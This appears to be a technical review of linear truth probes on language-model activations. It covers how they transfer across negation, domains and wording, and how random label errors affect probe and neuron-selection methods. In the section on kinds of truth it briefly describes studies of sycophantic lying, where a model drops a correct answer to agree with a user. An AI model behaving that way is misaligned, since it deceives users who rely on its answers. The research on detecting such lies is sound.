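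Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a separate logistic probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". The probes were almost perfect on plain statements from layer 4. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", their AUROC was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, meaning they almost always scored false statements above true ones. From the middle layers on, the probes worked on negated statements too.

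One possible explanation is that the early layers represent whether the city and the country belong together, and "not" has little effect until later layers. A probe that detects this match would be right about every plain statement and wrong about every negated one.

Poulis and colleagues measured the change using the general direction $t_G$ and the polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ from Bürger and colleagues. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and $t_G$ about 10%. If these shares reflect the squared lengths of the two vectors, $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$, so a difference-in-means probe trained on plain statements would rank false negated statements above true ones.

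At layer 12 each direction explained about 33%, so such a probe could not separate negated statements. In deeper layers $t_G$ explained more. Bürger and colleagues worked at layer 12 of a similar model, so their two directions may describe a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of how it represents truth.

An AUROC below 0.5 can mean either that the truth direction ranks false statements above true ones or that the test set's labels are reversed, so it is a reason to check the labels but doesn't show that they are wrong.

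### Harder statements and different prompts

Poulis and colleagues also varied how much work it takes to check a statement. Checking "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" requires two facts, and probes for such statements had an AUROC of about 1. With five cities in the list, a probe trained on statements of the same kind reached only about 0.82. Most of this drop came from lengthening the list from two cities to three, when checking that every city matches is no longer enough.

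The probe trained on two-city lists scored 0.57 on five-city lists. About 0.18 of the fall from 1 to 0.57 occurs because even a probe trained on five-city lists can't fully separate true statements from false ones. The other 0.25 is lost because the direction doesn't transfer. Without the second probe, we might attribute the whole loss to poor transfer. Longer lists also make longer sentences, so counting may not be the only cause.

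Transfer was similarly limited in arithmetic. At layer 25, a probe could separate correct from incorrect sums with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", but a probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. Yet the one-operation probe averaged an AUROC of 0.96 on plain, negated and combined statements about cities, so some of what it detected was clearly not specific to arithmetic.

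Truth directions also depend on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it, the directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the original ones. Probes trained on the plain prompt lost much of their accuracy at some layers. Changing the final colon to a full stop made little difference, but dropping "Answer" brought the directions close to the originals again. Much of the change may therefore come from reading the activation one word later, not just from the question.

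Adding a passage of background text can also change the truth vector. *How Context Shapes Truth* compared truth vectors with and without such a passage in four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. The two vectors were almost perpendicular in early layers and moved closer in the middle ones. In later layers they stayed close for most datasets but moved apart again for some, notably when the passage contradicted what the model had learned.

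### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested transfer across a wider range of content in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used five kinds of truth:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C")
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
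- ethical, where the model judges whether an action is wrong

They added two datasets about lying. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model a science or maths question, then asked it again with a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. A reply counts as a lie if the model abandons its first answer to agree with the user. In the honest comparison, the user prefers the model's first answer.

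For expectation-inverted lying, researchers asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and paired this prompt with true and false statements. The user expects falsehoods in this setup, so a true statement counts as a lie.

| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one dataset | The same dataset | above 0.95 |
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
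| One of the five kinds of truth | Either kind of lying | about 0.55 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five kinds of truth | about 0.28 |

Probes for any one of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four. The two lying datasets did not fit this pattern, possibly for different reasons.

The AUROC of 0.28 is partly a result of how the labels are defined. In the expectation-inverted data, "honest" means false, so a probe that learned factual falsehood from these labels should do worse than chance on ordinary facts. Reversing its output would give 0.72. The labels correctly describe a property other than factual truth.

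Factual probes fail more clearly on sycophantic lies. They still failed when Ying and colleagues repeated the test using only questions that the model had originally answered correctly. On those questions, the sycophantic reply is false and the honest reply is true, so the labels for honesty and factual truth agree.

Post-training may contribute to poor transfer to sycophantic lying. Probes trained on facts detected it with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of the 8B and 70B Llama models, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. In the two Qwen pairs, a similar drop appeared only with stronger regularisation.

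A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each dataset as the best probe trained on a single dataset. Ying and colleagues conclude that some truth directions in language models work in almost all domains, some work in only one, and others fall in between. A probe trained on one domain may pick up a mixture of these directions, which would explain why it can fail in other domains even though a more general direction exists.

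### Do different tasks share a direction?

Earlier results seem to contradict this. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct. They used seven question sets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics, and mainly report results for the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Probes transferred fairly well between general-knowledge sets, but poorly between those sets and the ones on biology or mathematics.

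Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Azizian and colleagues also fitted sparse probes, which were as accurate as the ordinary ones, and compared their supports (the coordinates with nonzero weights). The supports overlapped by less than 15% for most pairs of tasks, but by more than 30% for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two similar datasets between which probes did transfer.

As with the lists of H-neurons, a small overlap between probes doesn't show that the representations are separate. To interpret the overlap, we would need to know how much two probes overlap when each is fitted to a different half of the data from the same task.

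Cosine similarity can also mislead. In the experiments by Ying and colleagues, it was near zero for most pairs of domains, even some with a transfer AUROC of 0.99. They propose a version that takes account of how much the activations vary in each direction:

$$\cos_\Sigma(\theta_A, \theta_B) = \frac{\theta_A^\top \Sigma\, \theta_B}{\sqrt{\theta_A^\top \Sigma\, \theta_A}\,\sqrt{\theta_B^\top \Sigma\, \theta_B}},$$

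where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Take the probes $\theta_A = (1, 3, 0)$ and $\theta_B = (1, 0, 3)$, and suppose the coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances of 1, 0.01 and 0.01. The ordinary cosine is $1/10 = 0.1$. The weighted version is $1/1.09 = 0.92$, because the large weights on the second and third coordinates hardly affect any score.

Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This is less surprising given that the weighted cosine is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If a probe trained on the test domain is nearly perfect, a second probe whose scores closely match its scores must also do well, but the measure doesn't explain why the scores match.

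Azizian and colleagues observed the failed transfers directly, so a better measure of similarity can't remove them. Several differences between the experiments could account for the failures. Ying and colleagues mostly gave a much larger model prepared statements in a uniform format and read a middle layer, while Azizian and colleagues read the last layer after the model had written its own answer. An AI judge labeled those answers, and if it made different mistakes on different tasks, label errors could explain some of the apparent failure to transfer.

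The papers' results for joint training are more alike than their titles suggest. Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven tasks was only slightly worse than seven separate probes. But a joint probe can work without any shared representation of truth. Suppose truth in two domains lies along perpendicular vectors $t_1$ and $t_2$, and the activations in each domain don't vary along the other's vector. Then the probe $t_1 + t_2$ works in both domains, although neither $t_1$ nor $t_2$ transfers to the other domain. Azizian and colleagues also found that adding up the separately trained probes worked about as well as joint training.

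A stricter test leaves one domain out. When Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six tasks and tested them on the seventh, the AUROC fell substantially, and neither a weighted sum of the six directions nor a more complex network closed the gap. At the default threshold, the six-task probes accepted 34% of wrong answers on average. Setting the threshold more cautiously reduced this to 9%, but also reduced the share of correct answers accepted from 52% to 24%.

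The joint probe from Ying and colleagues was trained on examples from every domain on which they tested it, so its success doesn't show how well a truth direction transfers to a new domain. Transfer by probes trained on a single kind of truth is better evidence for a shared direction, because their training data didn't include the test domain.

Both sets of results would be consistent if related domains share a truth direction, distant domains need their own, and a probe trained jointly on several domains combines these directions. We could test this by giving one model the same facts as prepared statements and as questions to answer, having people check the labels, and leaving one domain at a time out of the probe's training data. If transfer failed only for the model's own answers, then "this statement is true" and "my answer is correct" would probably be different properties inside the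 model.

### Unfamiliar wording

A probe can also fail when the content stays the same but the wording changes. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* altered statements from four datasets in several ways:

- one to five random typos
- a stray punctuation mark every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters
- negation, with the label reversed
- unusual word order, as in "Much to learn, you still have"
- machine translation into French or Spanish

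The experiment trained and tested new probes on each altered version, so it measured whether true and false statements remained separable, not whether an existing probe transferred. Negation did no harm here because a new probe can learn the direction that works for negated statements.

In Llama-3.1-8B, linear and nonlinear probes had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's original true–false statements. On altered versions, the probes separated true from false less well as the text became less familiar to the model, as measured by higher perplexity. The table gives the slope of AUROC against average perplexity for linear probes, so a more negative number means a faster fall.

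| Model | True–false statements | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.46 | −0.42 | −0.87 | −1.89 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −0.98 | −2.14 | −1.42 | −3.35 |
| OLMo-2-13B | −0.69 | −0.52 | −0.56 | −1.20 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The paper calls these slopes standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor can't be lower than −1, so the numbers must be on some other scale. We can use them to compare models and datasets, but not to calculate how many points AUROC drops per typo. The zeros for Gemma could mean that its representations are robust, or that the linear probe was near chance from the start and its AUROC had little room to fall.

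Gaps in the model's knowledge don't seem to explain the fall in separability. On MMLU questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly, separability started higher but fell about as quickly as on the full set. Translation was an exception to the link with perplexity, since it lowered the AUROC without making the text measurably less familiar.

Some of the fall may come from wrong labels. A typo in a name or number can change what a sentence claims, and a mistranslation can make a true statement false, while the stored label stays the same. Checking a sample of the altered statements by hand would show how often the labels are wrong.

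### How much could wording explain?

If the wording gives away the label, a probe can score well without detecting truth. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured this for the datasets from Marks and Tegmark. Garg trained classifiers on short sequences of words and characters, with no access to a language model, and called their accuracy the floor. To show how far a probe exceeds it, Garg used

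$$U = \frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}.$$

Within a single dataset, the floor was close to 50% for most topics, including 46% for cities. It was somewhat higher for Spanish words (65%) and CommonClaim (62%), and much higher for "larger than" (99%) and "smaller than" (97%) statements. The wording of these comparisons can predict their labels, since a statement that ends in "larger than ninety-five" is nearly always false. Even perfect accuracy on them is therefore almost no evidence that a probe detects anything beyond what is in the text.

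Transfer to another dataset is a better test, as long as the wording cues don't transfer too. Garg trained the same kind of classifier on one dataset, tested it on another, and compared its accuracy with the published results for difference-in-means probes on LLaMA-2.

| Training statements | Test statements | Wording alone | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger and smaller numbers | Spanish words | 49% | 97% | 97% |
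| Cities and negations | Negated Spanish words | 50% | 96% | 99% |
| Cities | Negated cities | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| Larger numbers | Smaller numbers | 0% | 7% | 55% |

In the first two rows, a classifier that uses only the wording does no better than guessing, while the probes are almost perfect. For the first row, $U = (0.97 - 0.49)/(1 - 0.49) = 0.94$. These results are strong, but the probes could still be detecting something other than truth or wording. For instance, a classifier with no language model can't measure how familiar or probable a statement is, so this floor can't rule out a probe that relies on such a property.

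In the last two rows, the cues reverse. A high first number makes a "larger than" statement likely to be true and a "smaller than" statement likely to be false, so the wording classifier gets every test statement wrong. The 13B probe does almost as badly. It may be detecting which number is bigger without accounting for the word "smaller". The 70B probe does not follow the reversed cue, but at 55% it is hardly better than guessing.

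For the cities, the wording classifier had memorised pairs such as Paris and France, and inserting "not" reverses the label of every pair. The 70B probe scores about the same as this classifier, but it may not have memorised pairs, because a polarity-sensitive direction would produce the same reversal. Oddly, the larger model does worse here. The choice of layer might be responsible, because transfer to negated statements depends strongly on depth.

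A wording floor would also help us interpret the transfer between the five kinds of truth. Ying and colleagues had an AI model turn true claims into false ones, sometimes by changing a word or number and sometimes by adding "not". The word "not" may therefore be a sign of falsehood in four of the five datasets, and a probe that relies on it could transfer between those four. This can't explain all of the transfer, because the probes also transferred to the ethical judgements, where "This is not wrong" is often the correct answer.

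## Random label errors in the training data

Suppose we flip a fifth of a probe's training labels at random, then test the probe on statements with correct labels. The damage depends on how we fit $\theta$. The difference in means and LDA still converge to the direction they would have found with correct labels, but they need more data to get close to it. Logistic regression isn't guaranteed to converge to the same direction, although it probably still works well on most activation data.

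### Why the difference in means keeps its direction

Let $a$ be the share of statements labelled true that are really false, and $b$ the share of those labelled false that are really true. Since the errors are random, the mislabelled false statements are an ordinary sample of false statements, with mean $\mu^-$. The same holds for the mislabelled true ones and $\mu^+$. The means of the two labelled groups are therefore mixtures:

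$$\tilde\mu^+ = (1-a)\,\mu^+ + a\,\mu^-, \qquad \tilde\mu^- = b\,\mu^+ + (1-b)\,\mu^-.$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\tilde\mu^+ - \tilde\mu^- = (1-a-b)\,(\mu^+ - \mu^-).$$

The vector gets shorter but still points the same way, as long as $a + b$ is below 1. In the earlier example with four statements, $\theta_{\text{DM}}$ was $(2, 0)$. With 20% errors in each group it becomes $(1.2, 0)$, which ranks every statement in the same order, so the AUROC is unchanged. *An Average Classification Algorithm* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) proves this for equal error rates and extends it to unequal ones.

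The shares $a$ and $b$ are fractions of the answers given each label, whereas a grader's error rates are fractions of the answers that are actually correct or incorrect. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, for example, stores labels that count an answer as incorrect whenever the grader could not parse it, so a correct answer can be labelled false. If a grader rejects 20% of 500 correct answers and accepts none of 500 incorrect ones, the 400 answers labelled true are all correct, so $a = 0$. The 600 labelled false include 100 correct ones, so $b = 1/6$, and the difference in means is five-sixths as long as it would be with correct labels.

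Unequal errors also move the cut-off. The midpoint between the two labelled means shifts towards the real mean of the true statements by $(b-a)/2$ of the distance between the real means, which is one-twelfth here. The probe will therefore classify slightly more true statements as false, although it will still rank the statements in the same order.

### The cost in data

These formulas describe averages over unlimited data. With $n$ statements, the estimated difference in means also contains chance error, which turns the vector away from the right direction. Van Rooyen and colleagues give a bound on this error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, whether or not the labels are correct. Wrong labels therefore shrink the signal while leaving the chance error about the same size. To get the same precision, we need about

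$$\frac{1}{(1-a-b)^2}$$

times as much data. With 20% errors in each group, this is $1/0.36$, or 2.8 times as much.

A simple model shows what happens if we don't collect more. Suppose activations have $d$ independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1 within a class, and the two class means are a distance $\Delta$ apart. With equal numbers of statements in both groups, the expected AUROC on correctly labelled test statements is approximately

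$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{4d}{n\,(1-a-b)^2\,\Delta^2}}}\right).$$

The table uses $d = 4{,}096$ and $\Delta = 4$.

| Wrong labels in each group | Data needed for equal precision | AUROC with 1,024 statements | AUROC with 10,240 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 times | 0.977 | 0.997 |
| 10% | 1.6 times | 0.961 | 0.996 |
| 20% | 2.8 times | 0.927 | 0.994 |
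| 30% | 6.3 times | 0.853 | 0.987 |
| 40% | 25 times | 0.710 | 0.935 |

Real activations are far from independent, so the exact numbers shouldn't be taken seriously. But in general, random errors in 10% of the labels should do little damage, and the damage should grow quickly as the error rate approaches 50%. A large dataset with some random errors can also give a better probe than a small, clean one. Here, a probe trained on 10,240 statements with 30% errors did better than one trained on 1,024 with none.

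### LDA keeps its direction too

LDA multiplies the difference in means by the inverse of the within-class covariance $\Sigma$, so we also have to check what wrong labels do to $\Sigma$. Write $\delta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$. Each labelled group now mixes two clusters whose centres are separated by $\delta$, which adds spread along $\delta$ and nowhere else:

$$\tilde\Sigma = \Sigma + c\,\delta\delta^\top, \qquad c = p\,a(1-a) + (1-p)\,b(1-b),$$

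where $p$ is the share of statements labelled true. A standard identity for the inverse of such a matrix gives

$$\tilde\theta_{\text{LDA}} = \tilde\Sigma^{-1}(1-a-b)\,\delta = \frac{1-a-b}{1 + c\,\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\Sigma^{-1}\delta.$$

The fraction is a single number, so the direction doesn't change. In the four-statement example, $\theta_{\text{LDA}}$ is $(5, -6)$ and $\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ is 10. With 20% errors in each group, $c = 0.16$ and the fraction is $0.6/2.6 = 0.23$, so $\theta_{\text{LDA}}$ becomes $(1.15, -1.38)$. The argument still holds if shrinkage adds a fixed multiple of the identity to $\Sigma$.

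*Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) gives a shorter proof. LDA finds the same direction as least-squares regression on the labels. Least squares inverts only one matrix, the overall covariance of the activations, which doesn't depend on the labels. Random flips at an equal rate in both classes therefore only rescale the result.

### Where logistic regression can fail

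Long and Servedio proved in 2010 that random label errors can make logistic regression fail. Their result covers every loss that is a convex function of the score and falls towards zero as the score favours the correct label more strongly. For any error rate above zero, they showed how to construct data that a linear probe can separate perfectly when the labels are correct. If labels are then flipped at random at that rate, minimising such a loss produces a probe that does no better than guessing.

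We rescale their example and add false statements. A quarter of the true statements have the activation $(20, 0)$, another quarter have $(1, 5)$, and the remaining half have $(1, -1)$. The false statements are mirror images, at $(-20, 0)$, $(-1, -5)$ and $(-1, 1)$. The first coordinate alone separates the classes. The table shows how each probe scores the true statements when we fit it to unlimited data. We rescale the difference-in-means and LDA scores for readability.

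| Probe | Direction | $(20, 0)$ | $(1, 5)$ | $(1, -1)$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, any error rate below 50% | $(5.75, 0.75)$ | 115 | 9.5 | 5 | 100% |
| Logistic regression, correct labels | approaches $(1, 0)$ | 20 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Logistic regression, 20% errors | $(0.08, 0.13)$ | 1.64 | 0.73 | −0.05 | 50% |
| LDA, any error rate below 50% | $(0.51, 0.95)$ | 10.2 | 5.3 | −0.4 | 50% |

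The statements at $(20, 0)$ cause the failure. When one of them is mislabeled, its loss grows about 20 times as fast as the first weight, so logistic regression keeps that weight small. The classification of the other true statements then depends more on the second weight, which they push in opposite directions. Those at $(1, 5)$ push harder because their second coordinate is larger, so the probe misclassifies those at $(1, -1)$. Logistic regression still classifies every statement correctly with 5% label errors, but fails with 10%. Moving the statements at $(20, 0)$ further out would cause the same failure at a lower error rate.

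The original example contains only true statements, and its probe has no constant term $b$. Van Rooyen and colleagues point out that adding a constant would make that version trivial, because the probe could label every statement true. The mirrored false statements prevent this because, by symmetry, they make the best constant zero, so the failure remains.

LDA misclassifies half the statements here even with correct labels. The guarantee that LDA keeps its direction under random label errors is useful only if that direction classifies statements well when the labels are correct.

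### A loss that ignores random errors

Van Rooyen and colleagues propose a loss that avoids the problem. Let $y$ be 1 for a true label and −1 for a false one, and let $v$ be the probe's score. Support vector machines use the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - yv)$, which stops at zero once a statement is on the right side by a wide enough margin. The "unhinged" loss removes the stop:

$$\ell(y, v) = 1 - yv.$$

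For any score, the losses for the two possible labels add up to 2. If we flip labels with probability $\rho$, the expected loss is therefore

$$(1-\rho)\,\ell(y,v) + \rho\,\ell(-y,v) = (1-2\rho)\,\ell(y,v) + 2\rho.$$

This is the original loss multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, so the same probe minimises both losses. In the example above, a mislabelled statement at $(20, 0)$ still has a large loss, but the correctly labelled ones next to it now have equally large negative losses. Van Rooyen and colleagues define a strong version of this property and prove that the only convex losses with it are the original loss and its rescaled and shifted versions.

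With an L2 penalty of strength $\lambda$, the solution is the average of $y\,h$, divided by $\lambda$. If we first subtract the overall mean activation, as most probing studies do, the solution points in the same direction as the difference in means. The difference-in-means probe is therefore the robust linear classifier that this theory leads to, although researchers originally chose it for other reasons.

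Van Rooyen and colleagues tested both losses on Long and Servedio's points, with 800 training examples and 125 repetitions. The table shows the average error rate on correctly labelled test data. It also includes results for the housing dataset, a standard benchmark unrelated to language models.

| Flipped labels | Constructed points, hinge | Constructed points, unhinged | Housing, hinge | Housing, unhinged |
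|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 15% | 0% | 6% | 5% |
| 20% | 21% | 0% | 6% | 5% |
| 30% | 38% | 0% | 8% | 5% |
| 40% | 42% | 0% | 14% | 9% |

On the ordinary dataset, the hinge loss hardly gets less accurate until 40% of the labels are wrong. A loss that is robust to label errors can also make more mistakes when the labels are correct. On another of their benchmarks, the unhinged loss had an error rate of 19% with correct labels, compared with 5% for the hinge loss, and it did better than the hinge loss only once about 20% of the labels were wrong. In Lee and colleagues' tests on activations, the difference in means also did much worse than regularised logistic regression, and a few random label errors are unlikely to close that gap.

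### What regularisation does

A strong L2 penalty also makes logistic regression robust to random label errors, because it pushes the solution towards the difference in means. The penalty keeps scores near zero, where the logistic loss is almost a straight line, like the unhinged loss. Long and Servedio also showed that an L1 penalty doesn't have this effect.

Typical penalties are much too weak for this guarantee. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that a support vector machine matches the unhinged solution when $\lambda$ is at least the largest squared length of any activation. With 4,096 coordinates, each rescaled to a variance of 1, that squared length is at least about 4,000. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trains a hallucination detector with $C = 1$, which in the usual software convention means $\lambda = 1/n$ in the notation used here, or 0.0005 for 2,000 training examples. A $\lambda$ below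 the threshold may also be enough, but this one is millions of times smaller.

A weaker regularisation penalty still helps to reduce overfitting. A probe with 4,096 weights and only 2,000 training statements can usually fit any set of labels perfectly, including wrong ones. The penalty makes the probe's direction less likely to shift to fit individual mislabelled statements. *Grounding Probes* also limits the probe to the leading principal components, the directions in which activations vary most, so it has fewer weights with which to fit errors.

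### Why activations may be kinder

Long and Servedio's example depends on a particular arrangement of points. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, logistic regression finds the same direction when we flip labels at random, at any rate below 50%. If we rescale the activations so that they vary equally in every direction within each class, the data look the same after any rotation around the line through the two class means. Random label errors preserve this symmetry, so the best direction must lie along that line. Undoing the rescaling gives the LDA direction, which logistic regression also finds with correct labels.

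In general, as the error rate approaches 50%, all the scores shrink towards zero, where the logistic loss is close to quadratic. Logistic regression therefore moves towards the least-squares direction, which is the LDA direction. This badly hurts accuracy in the three-point example, where LDA gets half the statements wrong, but it should do little harm on data where LDA works well.

Activations seem to be closer to that case, since LDA with shrinkage detected hallucinations well in tests by Lee and colleagues. They didn't test the effect of label errors, though, and a small group of statements with extreme activations could still cause problems.

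### Distorted probabilities and corrected losses

A probe can keep its direction and still report misleading probabilities. If $\eta$ is the real probability that a statement is true, a flexible model trained on labels flipped at rate $\rho$ learns

$$\tilde\eta = (1-2\rho)\,\eta + \rho.$$

When 20% of the training labels are wrong at random, the probe gives a statement that is certainly true a probability of 0.8 and one that is certainly false a probability of 0.2. The 0.5 cut-off remains correct, but the probe is less confident than it should be. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (Olmin and Lindsten, 2022) demonstrates this with a small neural network on artificial data. Flipping 20% of the training labels lowered accuracy on clean test data only from 99.2% to 98.4%, but made the predicted probabilities clearly less certain. The paper also proves that losses designed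 to resist label errors don't guarantee accurate probabilities, and shows that models trained with these losses can still overfit the wrong labels.

One-sided errors also move the cut-off. Suppose 20% of true statements are labelled false, but no false statements are labelled true. The model then learns $\tilde\eta = 0.8\eta$ and classifies a statement as true only if its actual probability of being true, $\eta$, exceeds 62.5%.

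If we know the error rate, we can correct the loss. Natarajan and colleagues introduced the method that both papers by van Rooyen and colleagues describe. It replaces a loss $\ell$ with

$$\bar\ell(y, v) = \frac{(1-\rho)\,\ell(y, v) - \rho\,\ell(-y, v)}{1-2\rho}.$$

Averaged over random label flips, the corrected loss equals the original loss with the correct label. For example, a true statement with a score of 2 has an ordinary logistic loss of 0.127 if it is labeled "true" and 2.127 if it is labeled "false". With an error rate of 20%, the corrected losses are −0.540 and 2.794. The label is right 80% of the time, so the expected corrected loss is $0.8 \times (-0.540) + 0.2 \times 2.794 = 0.127$, the same as the ordinary loss with the correct label.

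For logistic regression, the correction has a simple form. The losses for the two labels always differ by $yv$, so

$$\bar\ell(y,v) = \ell(y,v) - \frac{\rho}{1-2\rho}\,yv.$$

The corrected loss is the ordinary loss plus a multiple of the unhinged loss, ignoring a constant. The more errors we expect, the more the probe behaves like a difference in means. But the corrected loss has no lower limit, so a probe with enough weights to fit every label could reduce it forever. Training such a probe therefore requires a penalty on large weights.

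The correction also requires an estimate of $\rho$, which can come from rechecking a random sample of labels by hand. If 40 out of 200 are wrong, the estimate is 20%, plus or minus about 5.5 percentage points. Another approach is to find the wrong labels and remove or replace them. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) compares several ways of doing this.

### A test on 113 datasets

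The largest experiment with label errors in activation probes compares logistic regression with probes built on a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a much longer one in which most entries are zero. Each entry is called a latent, and the hope is that it represents one recognisable concept. If a few latents represent the property we want to detect, a probe restricted to them should have fewer ways to fit wrong labels.

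Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on Google's Gemma-2-9B in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 binary classification datasets. Only a few concern truth, such as answers to TruthfulQA and science questions, while others cover spam, news topics or the sex of historical figures. For each dataset, they randomly flipped a share of the training labels, at 11 levels from 0% to 50%, and left the test labels unchanged.

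One probe was an L2-penalized logistic regression on the last token's activation at layer 20. The other used an SAE with about 16,000 latents. Kantamneni and colleagues selected the 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two labelled classes, then fitted an L1-penalized logistic regression to them.

On average, the SAE probe had no meaningful advantage at any of the 11 levels. It had the higher AUROC on some individual datasets, but it performed poorly as label errors increased. It also had no advantage in experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

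This result reversed an earlier, more positive one. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Subhash and Josh explain that SAE probes had seemed to do better on some very noisy datasets when they compared each method's best test scores. When they chose the method using validation data instead, they couldn't reliably identify the better one, and they concluded that the SAE probes' earlier better scores were probably due to chance.

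The derivations above suggest why sparsity may not help much. Building the SAE probe starts with ranking latents by their difference in means. Random label errors shrink all these differences by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same except for chance error. But ordinary logistic regression may already be fairly robust on the same activations, which leaves the SAE probe little to improve. The SAE also discards some information.

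Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, found the opposite with probes that detect personal information, such as names and addresses, in messages to an AI agent (*Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*). When researchers relabelled between 1% and 50% of the personal-information tokens in the training data with a different category, such as "phone" instead of "email", SAE probes generally did better than probes on raw activations. However, most of these probes were random forests, and Goodfire had found that another classifier worked better on raw activations. The task also requires sorting individual tokens into several categories. The SAE probes' advantage may therefore not apply to linear probes for truth.

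Kantamneni and colleagues also examined labels that were wrong to begin with. In CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. One sentence labelled "grammatical" was "Rub the cloth on the baby torn", but a logistic probe trained on the original labels still gave it a 93% chance of being ungrammatical. So a probe can help find errors in its own training data. However, these errors are probably not random. Overall, the probe agreed with the majority vote only about as well as the original labels did.

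### Selecting neurons when answers are swapped

No published experiment appears to have deliberately flipped labels and then repeated any of the neuron selections described earlier. The closest work changes something other than the labels. *Machine Unlearning for Robust DNNs* (2025), for instance, adds noise to images and sound recordings before selecting neurons to remove. The results below are therefore derivations, and any percentages that don't come from a named study are invented.

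In the frequency-based selection of Li and colleagues, a label error swaps a question's correct and incorrect answers, which reverses the sign of the attribution difference $D$. A neuron that supports the correct answer with $D = 0.05$ gets $-0.05$ on the swapped question and can't be salient there.

Suppose a neuron is salient on 45% of correctly labelled questions and on 5% of swapped ones. With 20% of the questions swapped, its overall share is

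$$0.8 \times 45\% + 0.2 \times 5\% = 37\%.$$

This neuron misses the 40% share threshold, although it would have passed with correct labels. A neuron that is salient on a share $s$ of correctly labelled questions and a share $r$ of mislabelled ones falls below the threshold once the error rate exceeds $(s - 0.4)/(s - r)$, which is 12.5% for this neuron. A neuron that is salient on 60% of correctly labelled questions would stay above the threshold until the error rate reached about 36%.

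Random label errors don't affect some of the wrong neurons. A neuron that always promotes the letter "A" is salient when "A" is the labelled answer, which happens about half the time with or without errors. Random errors can therefore remove neurons that respond to truth while keeping ones that respond to the answer format. The t-test would still reject the letter neuron, since its average $D$ stays near zero, but it would be less likely to confirm a neuron that supports correct answers. Swapping the labels on a share $e$ of the questions multiplies that neuron's average $D$ by $1-2e$ if its effect is equally strong on all questions.

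However, Li and colleagues first discard the questions that the model answers incorrectly, and this filter removes most swapped labels. When the model gives the right answer to a mislabelled question, it disagrees with the label and the question is dropped. A wrong label survives only if the model makes the same mistake. With 10% wrong labels and a model that is right 80% of the time, regardless of the label, the filter keeps:

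- $0.9 \times 0.8 = 72\%$ of all questions with correct labels
- $0.1 \times 0.2 = 2\%$ of all questions with wrong labels.

Wrong labels make up $2/74 = 2.7\%$ of the questions kept. With 20% wrong labels, this share rises to 5.9%. The neuron above would then have a share of about 42.6% and pass after all.

The filter removes more label errors when the model answers more questions correctly. Llama-3.1-8B was right on 62.2% of the TruthfulQA questions, so filtering would reduce the share of wrong labels from 10% to 6.3%. OLMo-2-7B was right on 50.8%, so the share would fall only to 9.7%. In the errors that remain, the model gives a false answer that is labeled true, so a neuron that strengthens whatever answer the model gives still counts as supporting truth.

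Methods that rank neurons by how often they pick the correct answer, such as TruthV, have no filter of this kind. If each question has two answers and a fraction $e$ of the labels are swapped, a neuron that is right with probability $q$ matches the labels with probability $e + (1-2e)q$. With 20% of the labels swapped, a neuron that is right 90% of the time matches them only 74% of the time. Its chance of matching at least 24 out of 30 labels drops from 97% to 30%. Neurons that guess at random are as likely to reach 24 as before, and as shown earlier, around 250 of Llama-2-7B's neurons would do so by luck. Adding questions would help far more here than a stricter cut-off.

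### Selecting neurons with an L1 penalty

Random label errors weaken the real correlations between neurons and labels but not the accidental ones. At the same L1 penalty, neurons with weaker signals drop out. If the researcher lowers the penalty to get them back, more neurons with only accidental correlations also enter. When two neurons are near-duplicates, which labels are wrong can also determine which neuron is selected.

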